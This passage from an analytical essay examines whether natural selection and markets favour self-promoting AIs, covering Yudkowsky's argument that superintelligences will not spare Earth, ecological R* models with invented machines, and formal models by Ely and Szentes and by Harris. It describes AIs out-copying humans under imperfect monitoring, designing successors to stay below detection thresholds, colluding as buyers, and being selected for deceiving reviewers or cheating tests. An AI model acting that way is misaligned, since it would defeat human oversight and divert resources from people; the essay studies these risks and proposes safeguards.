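But a singleton must control itself as well as its subjects. The same selection can act among its departments, police or software, just as Landry argues it can among the parts of a single AI. The singleton must also be in place before a locust-like AI becomes too strong to tax, and it would not be ready for a locust-like civilisation from elsewhere. Carlsmith concedes that a civilisation that had limited its own growth would lose to such aliens or get caught in arms races with them, but he suspects that life is so rare that we won't meet any.

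Controls on this scale are themselves dangerous. Carlsmith lists limits on space settlement, reproduction, technological progress and military power, along with a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. He compares the policy to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Such controls might produce a totalitarian state, or a stagnant one that could never correct its mistakes. He still concludes that the best futures probably require substantial constraint on competition, at least from locust-like values. Taxes and inspections seem a better starting point than controlling which minds may exist, because a government can repeal a mistaken tax.

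### The price of sparing the Earth

The arguments so far concern what an AI could give up and still keep its place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses what an AI would want. His MIRI piece *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* replies to people who expect superintelligent AIs to leave us alone because the Solar System has so many other resources.

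An AI would seem to give up very little by leaving us our sunlight. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose 0.000000045% of the energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, for $77.18, which Arnault could easily afford but still wouldn't send you.

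Yudkowsky doesn't expect trade to solve the problem either, for much the same reason that Hendrycks doubts reciprocity. He thinks an AI could get what humans offer more cheaply elsewhere, just as the billionaire Bernard Arnault wouldn't pay you $77 for a biscuit he could buy for less.

Yudkowsky's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that abundance alone will protect us. But an AI that did care about people could still spare their sunlight without losing its place. It might not have to care very much. If it gave the Earth's survival even one billionth of the weight it gave to everything else it could do with the Sun's output, it would let the Earth's sunlight through. Yudkowsky's argument depends on AIs not caring about us at all, or caring too little to give up even that much sunlight.

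Leaving the Earth to us takes that little from an AI only after it has finished its collectors. At the beginning, nearly all the power stations, mines and chip factories it can use are on the Earth. An AI that left them to us and started again in space with a thousandth as much machinery would be ten doublings behind one that kept them, or ten years if the machinery doubles every year.

If the considerate AI had no rivals, a ten-year delay would hardly matter. Each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of range, so in ten years it would lose about two parts in a billion, which is only around four times the Earth's share of the Sun's output. But if a rival stayed and used the Earth's factories, the considerate AI would be a thousandth of the rival's size. The Earth's early value therefore comes mostly from the head start it gives over rivals.

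The AI could also stay and try to keep the planet habitable, but that would soon limit its growth. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Industrial heat equal to 1% of that would warm the planet by roughly 0.6 degrees, before counting feedbacks such as melting ice. An industry that started at the 20 terawatts people use now and doubled every year would reach that level in about six years. Any further growth would have to happen elsewhere or make the Earth steadily hotter.

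An AI might also want the Sun's matter. The 2025 essay *On Eating the Sun* points out that computers need mass and energy, and that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. Leaving the Sun intact would therefore mean giving up nearly all the matter nearby. But an AI that took the Sun apart could still keep people alive with very little of that matter by lighting the Earth artificially. If the lamps wasted nothing, replacing all the sunlight that reaches us would take the fusion of about 280 kilograms of hydrogen a second, or four trillionths of the Sun's mass over a billion years.

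An AI that cared about us only slightly might be willing to spend resources on sunlight or lamps for us later, but not to give up the head start it would gain by building its industry on Earth, and it would have to decide about the head start first. If the AIs agreed to build their industry in space, they would all lose the same ten years, so none would fall behind the others by sparing the Earth.

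## Whether scarcity rewards self-repair or fast copying

A head start is a large advantage while AI systems have enough energy and matter to keep doubling. When supplies run short, how fast a type of system can copy itself matters less than how little energy and matter it needs to keep its numbers steady. A machine that repairs itself might need less than one that wears out quickly, in which case scarcity would favour self-repair over fast copying. Ecologists have a simple model of this kind of competition.

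### The lowest break-even level wins

Older models of competition recorded how much each species slowed the growth of the others but left out the cause. Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, traced the effect to what each species consumes. A population's growth rate depends on the available resources, minus its death rate. With one limiting resource and a widely used growth curve, the rate is

µR/(K + R) − m

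Here R is the amount of the resource available, µ is the fastest rate at which the type can copy itself, K is the resource level at which it copies at half that rate, and m is the rate at which it loses members. Setting the expression to zero gives the level at which the type breaks even:

R* = Km/(µ − m)

Suppose a type enters an area where the resource is above its break-even level. It multiplies and consumes more until the resource falls to that level and growth stops. A rival with a lower break-even level can still grow there, and it draws the resource down further until the first type dies out. This is the R* rule. "The R* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem" (Ju and DeAngelis, 2008) states that the species that can survive on the lowest level of a limiting resource will exclude all the others.

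Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by m gives R* = K/(µ/m − 1). A machine's average lifetime is 1/m, or ten months if its type loses members at a rate of 0.1 a month, so µ/m is the number of copies it would make in an average lifetime with unlimited supplies. If two types have the same K, scarcity favours the one with the higher µ/m, while unlimited supplies favour the one with the higher growth rate, µ − m.

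### Two invented machines

This example uses invented numbers to compare a self-repairing machine, the repairer, with a disposable one, the copier. Both have K = 10. The repairer spends part of its effort on upkeep, so it makes at most 0.8 copies a month, but its loss rate is 0.1. The copier makes up to 1.2 copies a month and has a loss rate of 0.3. The repairer therefore breaks even at a resource level of about 1.4, and the copier at about 3.3.

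| Available resource | Repairer's growth rate per month | Copier's growth rate per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

In this example, scarcity favours self-repair, because the repairer grows faster when the resource level is below 10 and the copier grows faster only above it. Once repairers have drawn the resource down to their break-even level, the copiers decline by about 14% a month, and a population of 10,000 would probably die out in just over five years.

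Booms can keep copiers ahead of repairers for a long time. If the two types start in equal numbers and the resource stays at 90 for a year, copiers will outnumber repairers by about 7 to 1. The repairers then need between 13 and 19 months of scarcity to catch up. If new supplies appeared often enough for booms to fill more than half the time, copiers would stay ahead indefinitely.

Long interruptions favour the repairers instead. If a million machines of each type received no supplies for 50 months, about 6,700 repairers would remain and probably no copiers. The biologist Van Valen argued more generally, in *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy*, that selection mostly favours the best average result over short periods and the best worst case over long ones. The figure of 6,700 is on the high side, though, because it assumes the repairers can keep repairing themselves without supplies.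 Without spare parts or power, they might fail as fast as the copiers.

### What the rule leaves out

Tilman assumes that species affect each other only by using resources. An AI that sabotaged its rivals or guarded a power station would break this assumption. If machines can keep others away from the resources they reach first, fast copiers could claim most of the mines during a boom and then keep more frugal rivals out.

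Machines also need several resources at once. Tilman calls two resources essential if neither can replace the other, and substitutable if either is enough alone. Chips and electricity are essential to an AI, while solar and nuclear power are largely substitutable. When two resources are essential, whichever is scarcer relative to need sets the growth rate. If repair saved chips but used a lot of electricity, the repairer could have the lower break-even level for chips and the copier for electricity. The winner would then depend on which resource was scarce, and both could persist if each used relatively more of the resource that limited it.

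The rule predicts well when its assumptions hold. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* tested it on two freshwater algae that need silicate. The study used measurements of each alga's growth to predict, correctly, that Asterionella would displace Synedra below 20°C and that Synedra would win above it. At 20°C the measurements showed no significant difference in silicate requirements, yet Synedra won from every starting mixture. The change of winner with temperature shows that a type's break-even level depends on its surroundings, so a machine that needs the least of a resource in a cool data centre might not need the least in a desert.

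In 2005 Miller and colleagues counted eight experimental papers that supported the R* rule and five that didn't. *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?* (2007) re-examined the same 13 papers and found that 12 of them supported it. But Ju and DeAngelis note that nearly all the support comes from microbes and plankton. Those organisms live in well-mixed water and can't own property, so we can infer little from this evidence about competitors that can.

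### Lotka's energy principle

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, the mathematician Alfred Lotka (1922) argued that natural selection favors the organisms best at directing available energy into preserving their species. If the energy supply is limited, the most efficient organism wins. If the supply can expand, efficiency still helps, but Lotka expected that the competition would eventually be between equally efficient types, and that the one better at tapping unused sources would win. Yeast show a related trade-off between growing fast and getting more growth from each unit of sugar.

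He concluded that natural selection tends to maximise the total flow of energy through the living world, "so far as compatible with the constraints". In *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, Bettencourt says this must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. That claim is too strong, because physics requires every organism to obtain energy but doesn't ensure that a population using more energy will displace one using less.

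To see why, suppose the two invented machines compete for 1,000 units of metal, each machine contains one unit, and all scrap returns to the common supply. The metal can support about 997 copiers or 999 repairers. To replace their losses, the copiers must build about 299 machines a month and the repairers about 100. If most of the energy goes into building, the copiers use roughly three times as much as the repairers, but the repairers still displace them. Ju and DeAngelis report that simple models also favour the R* rule over other generalisations.

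Lotka qualified his principle by pointing out that selection can only choose among the types that arise, though he thought suitable ones would probably appear sooner or later. He also said that its phrase about constraints still needed explaining. According to *What did Lotka really say?*, by "energy" he meant energy available to do work, and later physical restatements of his principle hold only under fairly strict extra conditions.

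His paper also describes how faster turnover can help when matter is scarce and energy isn't. In his example, the United States grew enough food for about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested twice a year, the same fields could feed twice as many people without holding more plants at any one time. Similarly, a factory that recycled old machines quickly would leave less metal sitting in scrapyards. This weakens the case for durability where the main drawback of a short life is that material sits idle between uses.

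### Why bodies stop short of full repair

Animals must also divide limited resources between lasting longer and reproducing more. *Exploring juventology* traces the best-known account of this choice, the disposable soma theory, to Thomas Kirkwood in 1977. The soma is the body apart from the cells that produce offspring. *Evolution of senescence* summarises the theory as saying that organisms put less effort into maintaining the soma than indefinite survival would require, because reproduction competes for the same effort. For example, a mouse that an owl will probably eat within a year gains little from tissues that could last ten years.

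The same reasoning applies to the disposable machine if it can shift some effort from copying to repair. Suppose accidents account for 0.05 of its monthly loss rate of 0.3 and wear for the other 0.25. Every 10% of its effort shifted to repair halves the loss from wear but cuts the top copying rate by 10% of its original value.

| Effort spent on repair | Loss rate | Copies per lifetime | Break-even level | Growth with unlimited supplies |
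|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.07 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 0.43 |

The break-even level is lowest when the machine spends about 40% of its effort on repair. Wear still causes about a quarter of its losses at that point, but further repair would prevent more copies than the longer life would add. With unlimited supplies, the best share is only about 5%, so scarcity favours much more repair in this example, though far from complete repair.

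In *Ageing and typical survivorship curves result from optimal resource allocation*, Cichoń and Kozłowski studied a much more detailed version of this problem. They calculated how an organism should divide its resources over its lifetime, and described ageing as a possible result of investing too little in repair to remove all the damage.

External danger usually reduces the value of repair. If accidents contributed 0.25 to the machine's loss rate and wear only 0.05, perfect repair would lower that rate by just a sixth, so repair would justify giving up at most a sixth of the copying rate. But *Effects of Extrinsic Mortality on the Evolution of Aging* found an exception in computer simulations. Greater danger generally produced faster maturing and ageing, but it produced later maturing and more investment in maintenance when mating took a lot of energy. The exception may matter for machines,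 because a new chip needs an extremely expensive factory.

*Exploring juventology* adds that, on Kirkwood's theory, organisms with little food reproduce less and put more into maintaining their cells. This agrees with the invented example, but it describes how an individual adjusts to a food shortage and doesn't show that frugal types displace wasteful ones.

Kirkwood's theory may also explain only part of ageing. *Evolution of ageing as a tangle of trade-offs* describes the theory's premise as a limited supply of energy that growth, reproduction and maintenance must share. Some deterioration may have another cause, such as genes that work well in youth but badly later, when selection hardly acts on them. Correcting such a fault need not reduce the number of offspring. A machine's designer could likewise fix a cooling fault in the design and make the machine last longer with almost no extra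 resources.

### What starved bacteria evolved

In 1993 Roberto Kolter's laboratory at Harvard Medical School studied what starvation selects for in the gut bacterium E. coli. The bacteria grew in rich broth to 5 to 10 billion per millilitre and ran out of food. Over the first week or so their numbers fell to about 100 million per millilitre and levelled off. The researchers added 3 microlitres of a ten-day-old culture to 3 millilitres of a one-day-old culture of the same strain. By these figures, cells from the old culture initially made up about one in 50,000 to 100,000 cells in the mixture. Each group resisted a different antibiotic, so the researchers could count them separately.

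Over the next two weeks, the cells from the old culture multiplied and took over, while those from the young culture died. In one similar mixture, the young cells fell from a billion per millilitre to a million in eight days. A small sample from another young culture did not take over, and often died out. Young cells survived in broth filtered from a ten-day-old culture, so the old cells had not left a lasting poison in the liquid.

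The most useful test of the effect of scarcity started both groups in equal numbers in fresh broth. Both grew to about 5 billion cells per millilitre, and the cells from the old culture pulled ahead only after the food ran out. The R* rule is one reason we would expect this from a type that needs less food.

But they didn't win by protecting themselves better. In one line, the team traced the advantage to a mutation in rpoS, a gene that switches on defences against starvation and other stresses. Moving the mutation into ordinary cells was enough to give them the advantage. *Prolonged Stationary-Phase Incubation Selects for lrp Mutations in Escherichia coli K-12* (Zinser and Kolter, 2000) describes this first mutation as a loss of function. The cells still needed some defence, since those with the gene completely disabled died quickly when the researchers mixed them with normal ones.

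Further takeovers followed. *Mutations Enhancing Amino Acid Catabolism Confer a Growth Advantage in Stationary Phase* (Zinser and Kolter, 1999) reported mutants that were better at breaking down amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. These amino acids probably came from dead cells nearby. Starvation therefore favoured cells that could grow on whatever nutrients remained, even if their defences were somewhat weaker. In longer experiments with E. coli, cultures that began identically evolved along different paths, and later takeovers were incomplete, so several mutant types coexisted.

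A similar change would reverse the result for the invented machines. If the copier got better at using scarce supplies and its K fell from 10 to 4, its break-even level would drop from 3.3 to 1.33, just below the repairer's 1.43. It would then win under scarcity even though it still wore out three times as fast as the repairer. The bacteria are good evidence that scarcity can transform a population quickly, but they are also a reason not to assume that scarcity will reward self-repair.

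### Costly repair, cheap copies and human technicians

Even if both types use scarce supplies equally well, self-repair loses if it slows copying too much. It cuts the hypothetical machine's loss rate to a third, so it is an advantage under scarcity only while the machine can still copy itself at more than a third of the copier's rate. If upkeep reduced the repairer's top rate below 0.4 copies a month, the copier would win at every resource level where either could grow. The copier would also win if replacement became easy enough for it to make more than 2.4 copies a month, even with its loss rate still at 0.3.

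Replacing software already takes very little energy or matter, so an AI with a damaged file has little reason to repair it if it can fetch another copy. Maintaining hardware takes much more. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive physically without people, including self-diagnosis, a supply of spare parts, energy, and the ability to run semiconductor factories. Yamakawa concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help could shorten this a great deal. That estimate rests on language models' ratings of how hard each technology would be, so it is less informative than the list, which shows that repairing hardware without people would take extensive resources.

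New chips are expensive too, which favours making old ones last, at least while chips are the limiting resource. If electricity is the limiting resource, replacing them may be better. Suppose a site has one megawatt of power, and new chips do twice as much work per unit of electricity as the old ones. The site would then do half as much work with old chips, even in perfect condition, as with new ones. Rapid progress in chip design therefore favours replacing machines that still work. Animals face less of this problem because offspring are rarely twice as efficient as their parents. The trade-off between repair and replacement would also affect which parts spread inside a single self-maintaining AI.

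Human technicians change the result most. Suppose people serviced the copiers, cutting their loss rate to 0.1 without slowing their copying. The copiers' break-even level would fall to about 0.9, and they would displace the self-repairing machines, which would still be using resources to maintain themselves. AI hardware depends on human maintenance today, so a shortage of chips or electricity creates little selection pressure for AIs to maintain themselves. If servicing slows the copiers' growth, for example because they must pay for it out of their earnings, their advantage shrinks, and it disappears if their growth slows enough.

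The repairers would disappear slowly, however. Once the serviced copiers had drawn the resource down, the number of repairers would fall by about 3% a month, and about 2% of them would remain after ten years. If the technicians then stopped work, the copiers would fail three times as fast and use less of the resource. As the supply recovered, the remaining repairers would multiply again, eventually by about 10% a month, until they had displaced the copiers.

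## Whether markets or human allocation can contain self-promoting machines

People currently supply machines with technicians, spare parts and electricity, and can reserve these for the machines that serve them. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in April 2023 that Hendrycks's argument gave too little weight to such choices. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that he didn't understand why Hendrycks found a purely verbal argument so strong, and asked for a formal model.

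Cowen wanted any model of AI evolution to include two ways that people influence it. People reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as when users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AIs should evolve to please us, at least for a while. People can also set the terms on which an AI works, as an employer does with a contract. An AI that did no work would attract no further investment and so leave fewer copies.

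Two later models cover parts of this. One puts self-copying machines in a competitive market. In the other, AIs design their successors and people decide which AIs get computing power.

### An economy in which machines build machines

The economists Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an economy where hardware *H* and electricity *E* produce an output *F*(*H*, *E*). The supply of electricity is fixed at 1. Each unit of output can become either a unit of new hardware or a unit of consumption, meaning the things people want for themselves. Hardware lasts for one round of production, so the economy must rebuild its whole stock every time, and people get what remains:

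consumption = *F*(*H*, 1) − *H*

Each added machine raises output by less than the last, because more machines share the same electricity. Consumption is highest when one more machine would add just enough output to replace itself.

The function *F* = 4*HE*/(*H* + *E*) makes the arithmetic easy. It is a simplified illustration, not the authors' own function, and it lacks some of the technical properties they assume. With *E* = 1, it allows these two economies:

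| | Efficient economy | Machine-only economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 | 3 |
| Electricity per machine | 1 | 1/3 |
| Total output | 2 | 3 |
| Output needed to replace the hardware | 1 | 3 |
| Consumption | 1 | 0 |

The machine-only economy produces more than the efficient one, but people get none of the output. It uses three times as much hardware and the same amount of electricity, so in this model self-promoting machines win by turning existing supplies into copies of themselves.

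The machines' software determines which economy results. Each machine's software contains a number *h*. The first *h* units of the machine's output become new machines with the same software, and people consume the rest. In the efficient economy *h* is 1, so each machine replaces itself and makes one unit for people. A machine with *h* = 1.2 makes 1.2 copies of itself and only 0.8 units for people. People decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug it, but they can't edit its software.

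The authors call an economy stable if a small number of machines with altered software can't outgrow the rest.

### Prices when buyers can read the software

Theorem 1 in the paper covers perfect transparency, where buyers know every machine's *h* and can pay a different price for each type. In the example's efficient economy, electricity costs 1 per unit. An ordinary machine makes two units of output, one to replace the machine and one to pay for the electricity, so the firm breaks even.

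Suppose buyers pay nothing for self-promoting machines, those with *h* above 1. A firm that runs a machine with an *h* of 1.2 on one unit of electricity spends 1, sells 0.8 units of consumption and is left with 1.2 machines that nobody will buy, so it loses 0.2. No other amount of electricity makes a profit either, so even a firm that doesn't care about the public good leaves the machine off, and the machine makes no copies.

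This supports Boudry and Friederich's point about domestication, that selection by far-sighted people needn't favour selfish traits even in a ruthless market. But the theorem proves only that some set of prices keeps the efficient economy stable. If every machine sold for 1, whatever its software, the 1.2 machine would earn 0.8 from consumption and 1.2 from its copies. That would cover the cost of the machine and its electricity, so the machine would break even and spread. So transparency lets buyers penalise self-promotion but doesn't ensure that they do.

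### Prices when buyers can't quite tell

At the other extreme, buyers can't distinguish the machines. Every machine then sells for the same price and gets the same electricity, and machines that make 1.2 copies of themselves increase by 20% per generation. But the machine-only economy is stable. Each machine makes exactly one copy with all its output, so no variant can make more. A variant that reserved a tenth of its output for people would make 0.9 copies and die out.

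The main result, Theorem 3, covers everything between these extremes. Buyers see a reading of how many copies a machine's maker produced, which equals the true number plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. Ordinary machines make one copy, so their readings fall between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*, and buyers treat any machine with a reading in that range as ordinary. To be as harsh as possible, the authors suppose that people destroy all of a deviant machine's copies whenever its reading is too high. The number of surviving copies per generation is then

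*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is at most *x*. For an ordinary machine this equals 1. Raising *h* slightly increases the first factor in proportion. The second factor hardly falls, because a slightly deviant machine gets an impossible reading only when the error is close to its maximum, and such errors are extremely rare.

Suppose that errors never exceed 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards that limit.

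| Extra copies made | Chance of detection | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |
| 10% | 50% | −45% |

Monitoring stops any machine that makes at least 2% too many copies, but smaller deviations spread. With readings ten times as accurate, only deviations below about 0.02% would spread. The limit never reaches zero, so the paper concludes that, however accurate the monitoring, the only stable economy is the one in which people consume nothing.

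Deviations of only 1% could eventually stop machines from making anything for people. Once machines that deviate by 1% had replaced the ordinary ones, the stock of hardware would grow by 1% every generation while the electricity supply stayed the same. In the example, each machine would have less electricity and make fewer goods for people, until after about 109 generations nearly three machines shared the supply and all their output went into copies. Reducing the electricity supply wouldn't help. With half as much, the economy would support 1.5 machines and still make nothing for people.

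### How robust the catastrophe is

The theorem doesn't cover how long the takeover would take. With errors of up to 0.1, deviants that make 1% too many copies need about 930 generations to grow from 1% of the machines to half. With readings ten times as accurate, the fastest deviants need about 92,000 generations. Better monitoring therefore greatly delays the takeover, even though it can't make the economy stable.

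The proof also requires errors to become vanishingly rare near their limit. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, monitoring would catch 5% of the machines that deviate by 1% in each generation, and their numbers would fall by 4%. So "even the slightest departure from perfect transparency" is too strong without this condition. But if errors had no limit, buyers could never rule out a mistake, and a machine whose maker seemed to have built five copies would still sell as ordinary.

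Buyers behave this way because the model's equilibrium contains only ordinary machines, and everyone knows it. Real buyers would know that some machines deviate. A regulator could go further and scrap every machine with a reading above 1.08. This would destroy 2% of ordinary machines and 4.5% of those that deviate by 1%. Each ordinary machine would leave 0.98 surviving copies per generation and each deviant about 0.96, so the deviants' share would shrink. The rule would also work against smaller deviations, because errors of about 0.08 are uncommon but not extremely rare. Prices alone wouldn't produce this result, because no firm would gain by scrapping a machine that was probably good.

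The assumption that machines always install their own software on their copies is just as important. Suppose that each generation, firms chose one machine in a hundred at random, wiped it and installed a verified original. No deviant in the table grows faster than about 0.5% a generation, so losing 1% would make them all dwindle without anyone having to identify them. This would work only if the firms had an original they were sure was clean, and if self-promoting software didn't block its own replacement.

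The cost of disposing of surplus machines also matters. The paper assumes that disposal costs at least a little, so firms keep the extra machines, though it says that free disposal would leave the analysis "qualitatively the same". In the example, the end point is the same, but consumption falls much more gradually. If firms scrapped surplus machines for free, 1% deviants would reduce consumption from 1 to 0.99 rather than to zero. Further deviants would outgrow these, so consumption would fall to 0.60 by the time the typical machine made 1.5 copies, and to 0.34 when it made two. By then firms would be scrapping half of all new machines immediately and would easily notice the problem.

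### Cowen's reply to the model

Cowen saw an early draft in October 2023. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that he was pleased somebody had finally modelled some of these claims, and he suggested three changes.

His first was to drop constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling both hardware and electricity doubles output. If unit costs rose with size, it would be harder for machines to keep multiplying. That would shrink the machine-only economy but wouldn't obviously protect the efficient one, because as long as machines make anything for people, a deviant can use some of that output to copy itself.

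Cowen also wanted a richer set of contracts because, as he understood the draft, people could respond to a detected mutant only by destroying it. In the January 2024 version, destruction is the harshest of the penalties considered, and the paper argues that even this isn't enough. Contracts could help with AIs that respond to rewards, but the machines in the model don't, because *h* is a setting rather than a preference, and paying a machine more wouldn't change it.

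The third suggestion was to let mutants gain at the expense of other kinds of machine rather than at the expense of people. This could matter in an economy where mining robots and chip factories depend on each other. A robot that put all its output into making more robots might run out of chips.

### Inspection and the law

In Ely and Szentes's economy, neither firms nor governments keep records. A buyer sees one reading from a machine's maker and nothing about earlier generations. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that markets with AI agents will need institutions that people take for granted when dealing with each other, including registered identities, records of past behaviour and somebody to hold responsible.

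Records of descent would greatly weaken the case for catastrophe. One reading can't expose a 1% deviation when errors run up to 0.1, but pooling readings from about 150 related machines would average out the errors enough to show it clearly. A 0.1% deviation would take about 15,000 machines. Since a deviant type can do serious damage only when it is numerous, the evidence needed to detect it should accumulate as it spreads. This assumes that errors are independent and that the family tree is accurate. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents may be able to erase or falsify their records, and cite a model in which such manipulation can destroy cooperation.

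Liability is harder to arrange. The law could make a registered person or company responsible for everything an AI agent does, but few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. If the harm came from a 1% deviation that no instrument can detect in a single machine, the responsible party would have a good defence. Hadfield and Koh's alternative is to give AI agents legal personality, as corporations have, with assets that a court could seize. That might compensate victims, but it would also let self-promoting machines own the resources they need for copying.

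They also discuss licences for agents in areas such as finance or critical infrastructure, and argue that governments will need access to information that AI companies now keep secret. Governments already inspect drug factories, but they can test a drug without knowing how the factory works, whereas they can't rebuild an advanced AI model to examine it. Companies might also manipulate what they disclose, as banks have gamed regulators' stress tests.

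### When AIs redesign their successors

Software in Ely and Szentes's machines changes by small errors. An AI that writes its own successor might change nearly everything in one generation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, modelled this case. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, started from the Price equation, which Hendrycks also cites. If *z* is some trait, *f* is fitness and *f̄* is average fitness, then

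change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average of (*z′* − *z*)

The first term is the covariance between fitness and the trait, and is positive if fitter programs tend to have more of the trait. The second compares the trait's average value among a parent's offspring, *z′*, with its value in the parent, weighting each parent by its number of offspring.

The trait can be fitness itself. If offspring are as fit as their parents, the second term is zero and the first becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average. Variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. The statistician Ronald Fisher proved a version of this result in 1930. For example, suppose half the programs have a fitness of 1 and half have a fitness of 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so average fitness rises by a half, to 2.5, in the next generation. But if each program's offspring were 20% less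 fit than their parent, the second term would be −0.5 and the average would stay at 2.

Biologists can often treat mutations as small, random and roughly reversible. Even then, the fittest type doesn't always win. A type that multiplies threefold with 60% defective offspring leaves 1.2 good ones, while a type that multiplies twofold with 10% defective leaves 1.8. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, known as survival of the flattest.

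Programs that design programs fit Fisher's case less well, so Harris replaced mutation with a branching tree. Each program proposes successors, which propose their own, and no design appears twice. People can't choose what a program proposes, but they choose how much computing power its successors receive, and in the model this amount is the program's fitness. Making extra copies therefore doesn't raise a program's fitness unless people agree to run them.

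### Why fitness can fall

Harris shows that AIs need not become fitter under these conditions, even though people give the most computing power to the programs they prefer. Suppose that every program proposes just one successor, slightly worse than itself. People then have only worse and worse programs to run, and fitness may fall towards zero. Harris adds that a temporary decline might be a necessary step towards a better design.

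In this model, the lineage exponent determines a program's long-run success. It is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of the program's descendants in each generation. Suppose one program's descendants have a fitness of 1 and 4 in alternate generations, while another's always have 2.2. The first lineage has the higher ordinary average, 2.5, but it quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2. After 20 generations, the second lineage is nearly seven times as large.

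A program's lineage exponent can't be lower than that of any of its descendants, because their descendants are also its own. As designs branch, some lines keep the highest exponent, and where all the exponents exist, any line that falls below it eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. An AI that performs brilliantly but designs poor successors therefore loses to a mediocre AI that designs good ones. So people who judge an AI only by its own work may be giving computing power to the wrong lineage.

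### Locked copies

Developers can prevent a steady decline by keeping old versions. Harris first considers a weak form of this protection, in which every program has some minimum chance of producing a successor as fit as itself. If that minimum is 10%, the geometric mean of the population's fitness can't stay below a tenth of the best fitness any program could reach. But fitness can still swing up and down forever.

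Locked copies, which produce only exact copies of themselves with the same fitness, give a stronger guarantee. If at least a tenth of every program's successors are locked copies of it, and fitness has an upper limit, nearly the whole population ends up close to the best fitness it can reach. Suppose the limit is 2. At least a tenth of the offspring of unlocked programs near the limit are locked, so these unlocked programs can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 1.95 grow by a factor of 1.95 and outgrow them by about 55 to 1 in 50 generations.

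Selection then fills the population with locked copies, although the few remaining unlocked programs may still produce a better design. With no upper limit on fitness, a new design might be so successful that it overwhelms all the old copies, even if most of its successors are useless. Poor programs could then remain a large share of the population indefinitely.

Locking is fairly realistic, since real developers can store and rerun old models. The assumption that a locked copy's fitness never changes is unrealistic, because people may give less computing power to a model from three years ago if their needs have changed or attackers have learned its weaknesses. Locking preserves whatever people reward and doesn't favour restraint, so an AI that held back would last only if people gave its successors as much computing power as they gave to others.

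Even near-perfect selection may not prevent a disaster. Harris shows that if a program's usefulness depends smoothly on its fitness and can't be infinitely bad, expected usefulness settles at the level for the highest fitness. This result no longer holds if one bad program could cause a catastrophe, because a share of the population that shrinks towards zero can still include such a program.

### When selection favours deception

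Cowen expected AIs to evolve to please us, and Harris's model shows how this could go wrong. Suppose people allocate computing power by a score that adds an AI's real usefulness to its ability to mislead its reviewers. An honest program worth 8 points scores 8. A deceptive one is worth 6 but gains 3 by making its work look better than it is. It scores 9 and gets 12.5% more computing power than the honest one, so it grows from 1% of the population to half in about 39 generations.

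In this example, people must give up some usefulness to get the more deceptive program. Harris proves a related result for the case where an AI can be both maximally useful and maximally deceptive. With locked copies and bounded fitness, selection pushes both qualities to their maximum.

He suggests replacing human judgement with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. An AI can't raise its score on such a task by charming a reviewer, but it might still find a way to cheat, and a cheat worth 3 points would beat the honest program just as deception did. Selection would then favour skill at exploiting the test instead of misleading people. That seems an improvement, though a smaller one if the grader is itself a language model, because an AI that learns to mislead a system trained on human writing may also get better at misleading humans. Many useful jobs,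 such as giving advice, also lack an objective test.

### Deliberate redesign and cooperation among AIs

Each model leaves out something that the other includes. Ely and Szentes include imperfect monitoring but allow only small, accidental changes. Harris allows large, directed changes but assumes that a program gets exactly the computing power people allot to it and cannot take more.

Large accidental changes would make Ely and Szentes's monitoring more effective. In the earlier table, a redesign that raised copying by 5% would die out, and only changes below 2% would survive. Deliberate changes could make the monitoring less effective, because an AI that understood it could design successors that made 1% too many copies, the deviation that spreads fastest. This goes beyond what either model assumes, since the AI would have to want to spread or have been selected for designing successors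 that spread. Pooled records and random reinstallation would still work against such an AI.

Harris says that his model also excludes coalitions, communication between AIs, and AIs that change their designs in response to people or to one another. It doesn't let programs merge or borrow code either. Borrowing code could help both harmful tricks and repairs spread between lineages.

Cooperation between AIs might do the most damage where markets look safest, because Theorem 1 depends on buyers refusing to pay for self-promoting machines. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make purchases on people's behalf, and report that pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level in experiments and in real markets. If AI buyers likewise learned to pay full price for each other's copies, self-promoting machines would break even and spread, even though everybody could read their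 software. The buyers' owners would be paying for machines that made fewer goods for people, so they would have a reason to stop the practice once they noticed it.

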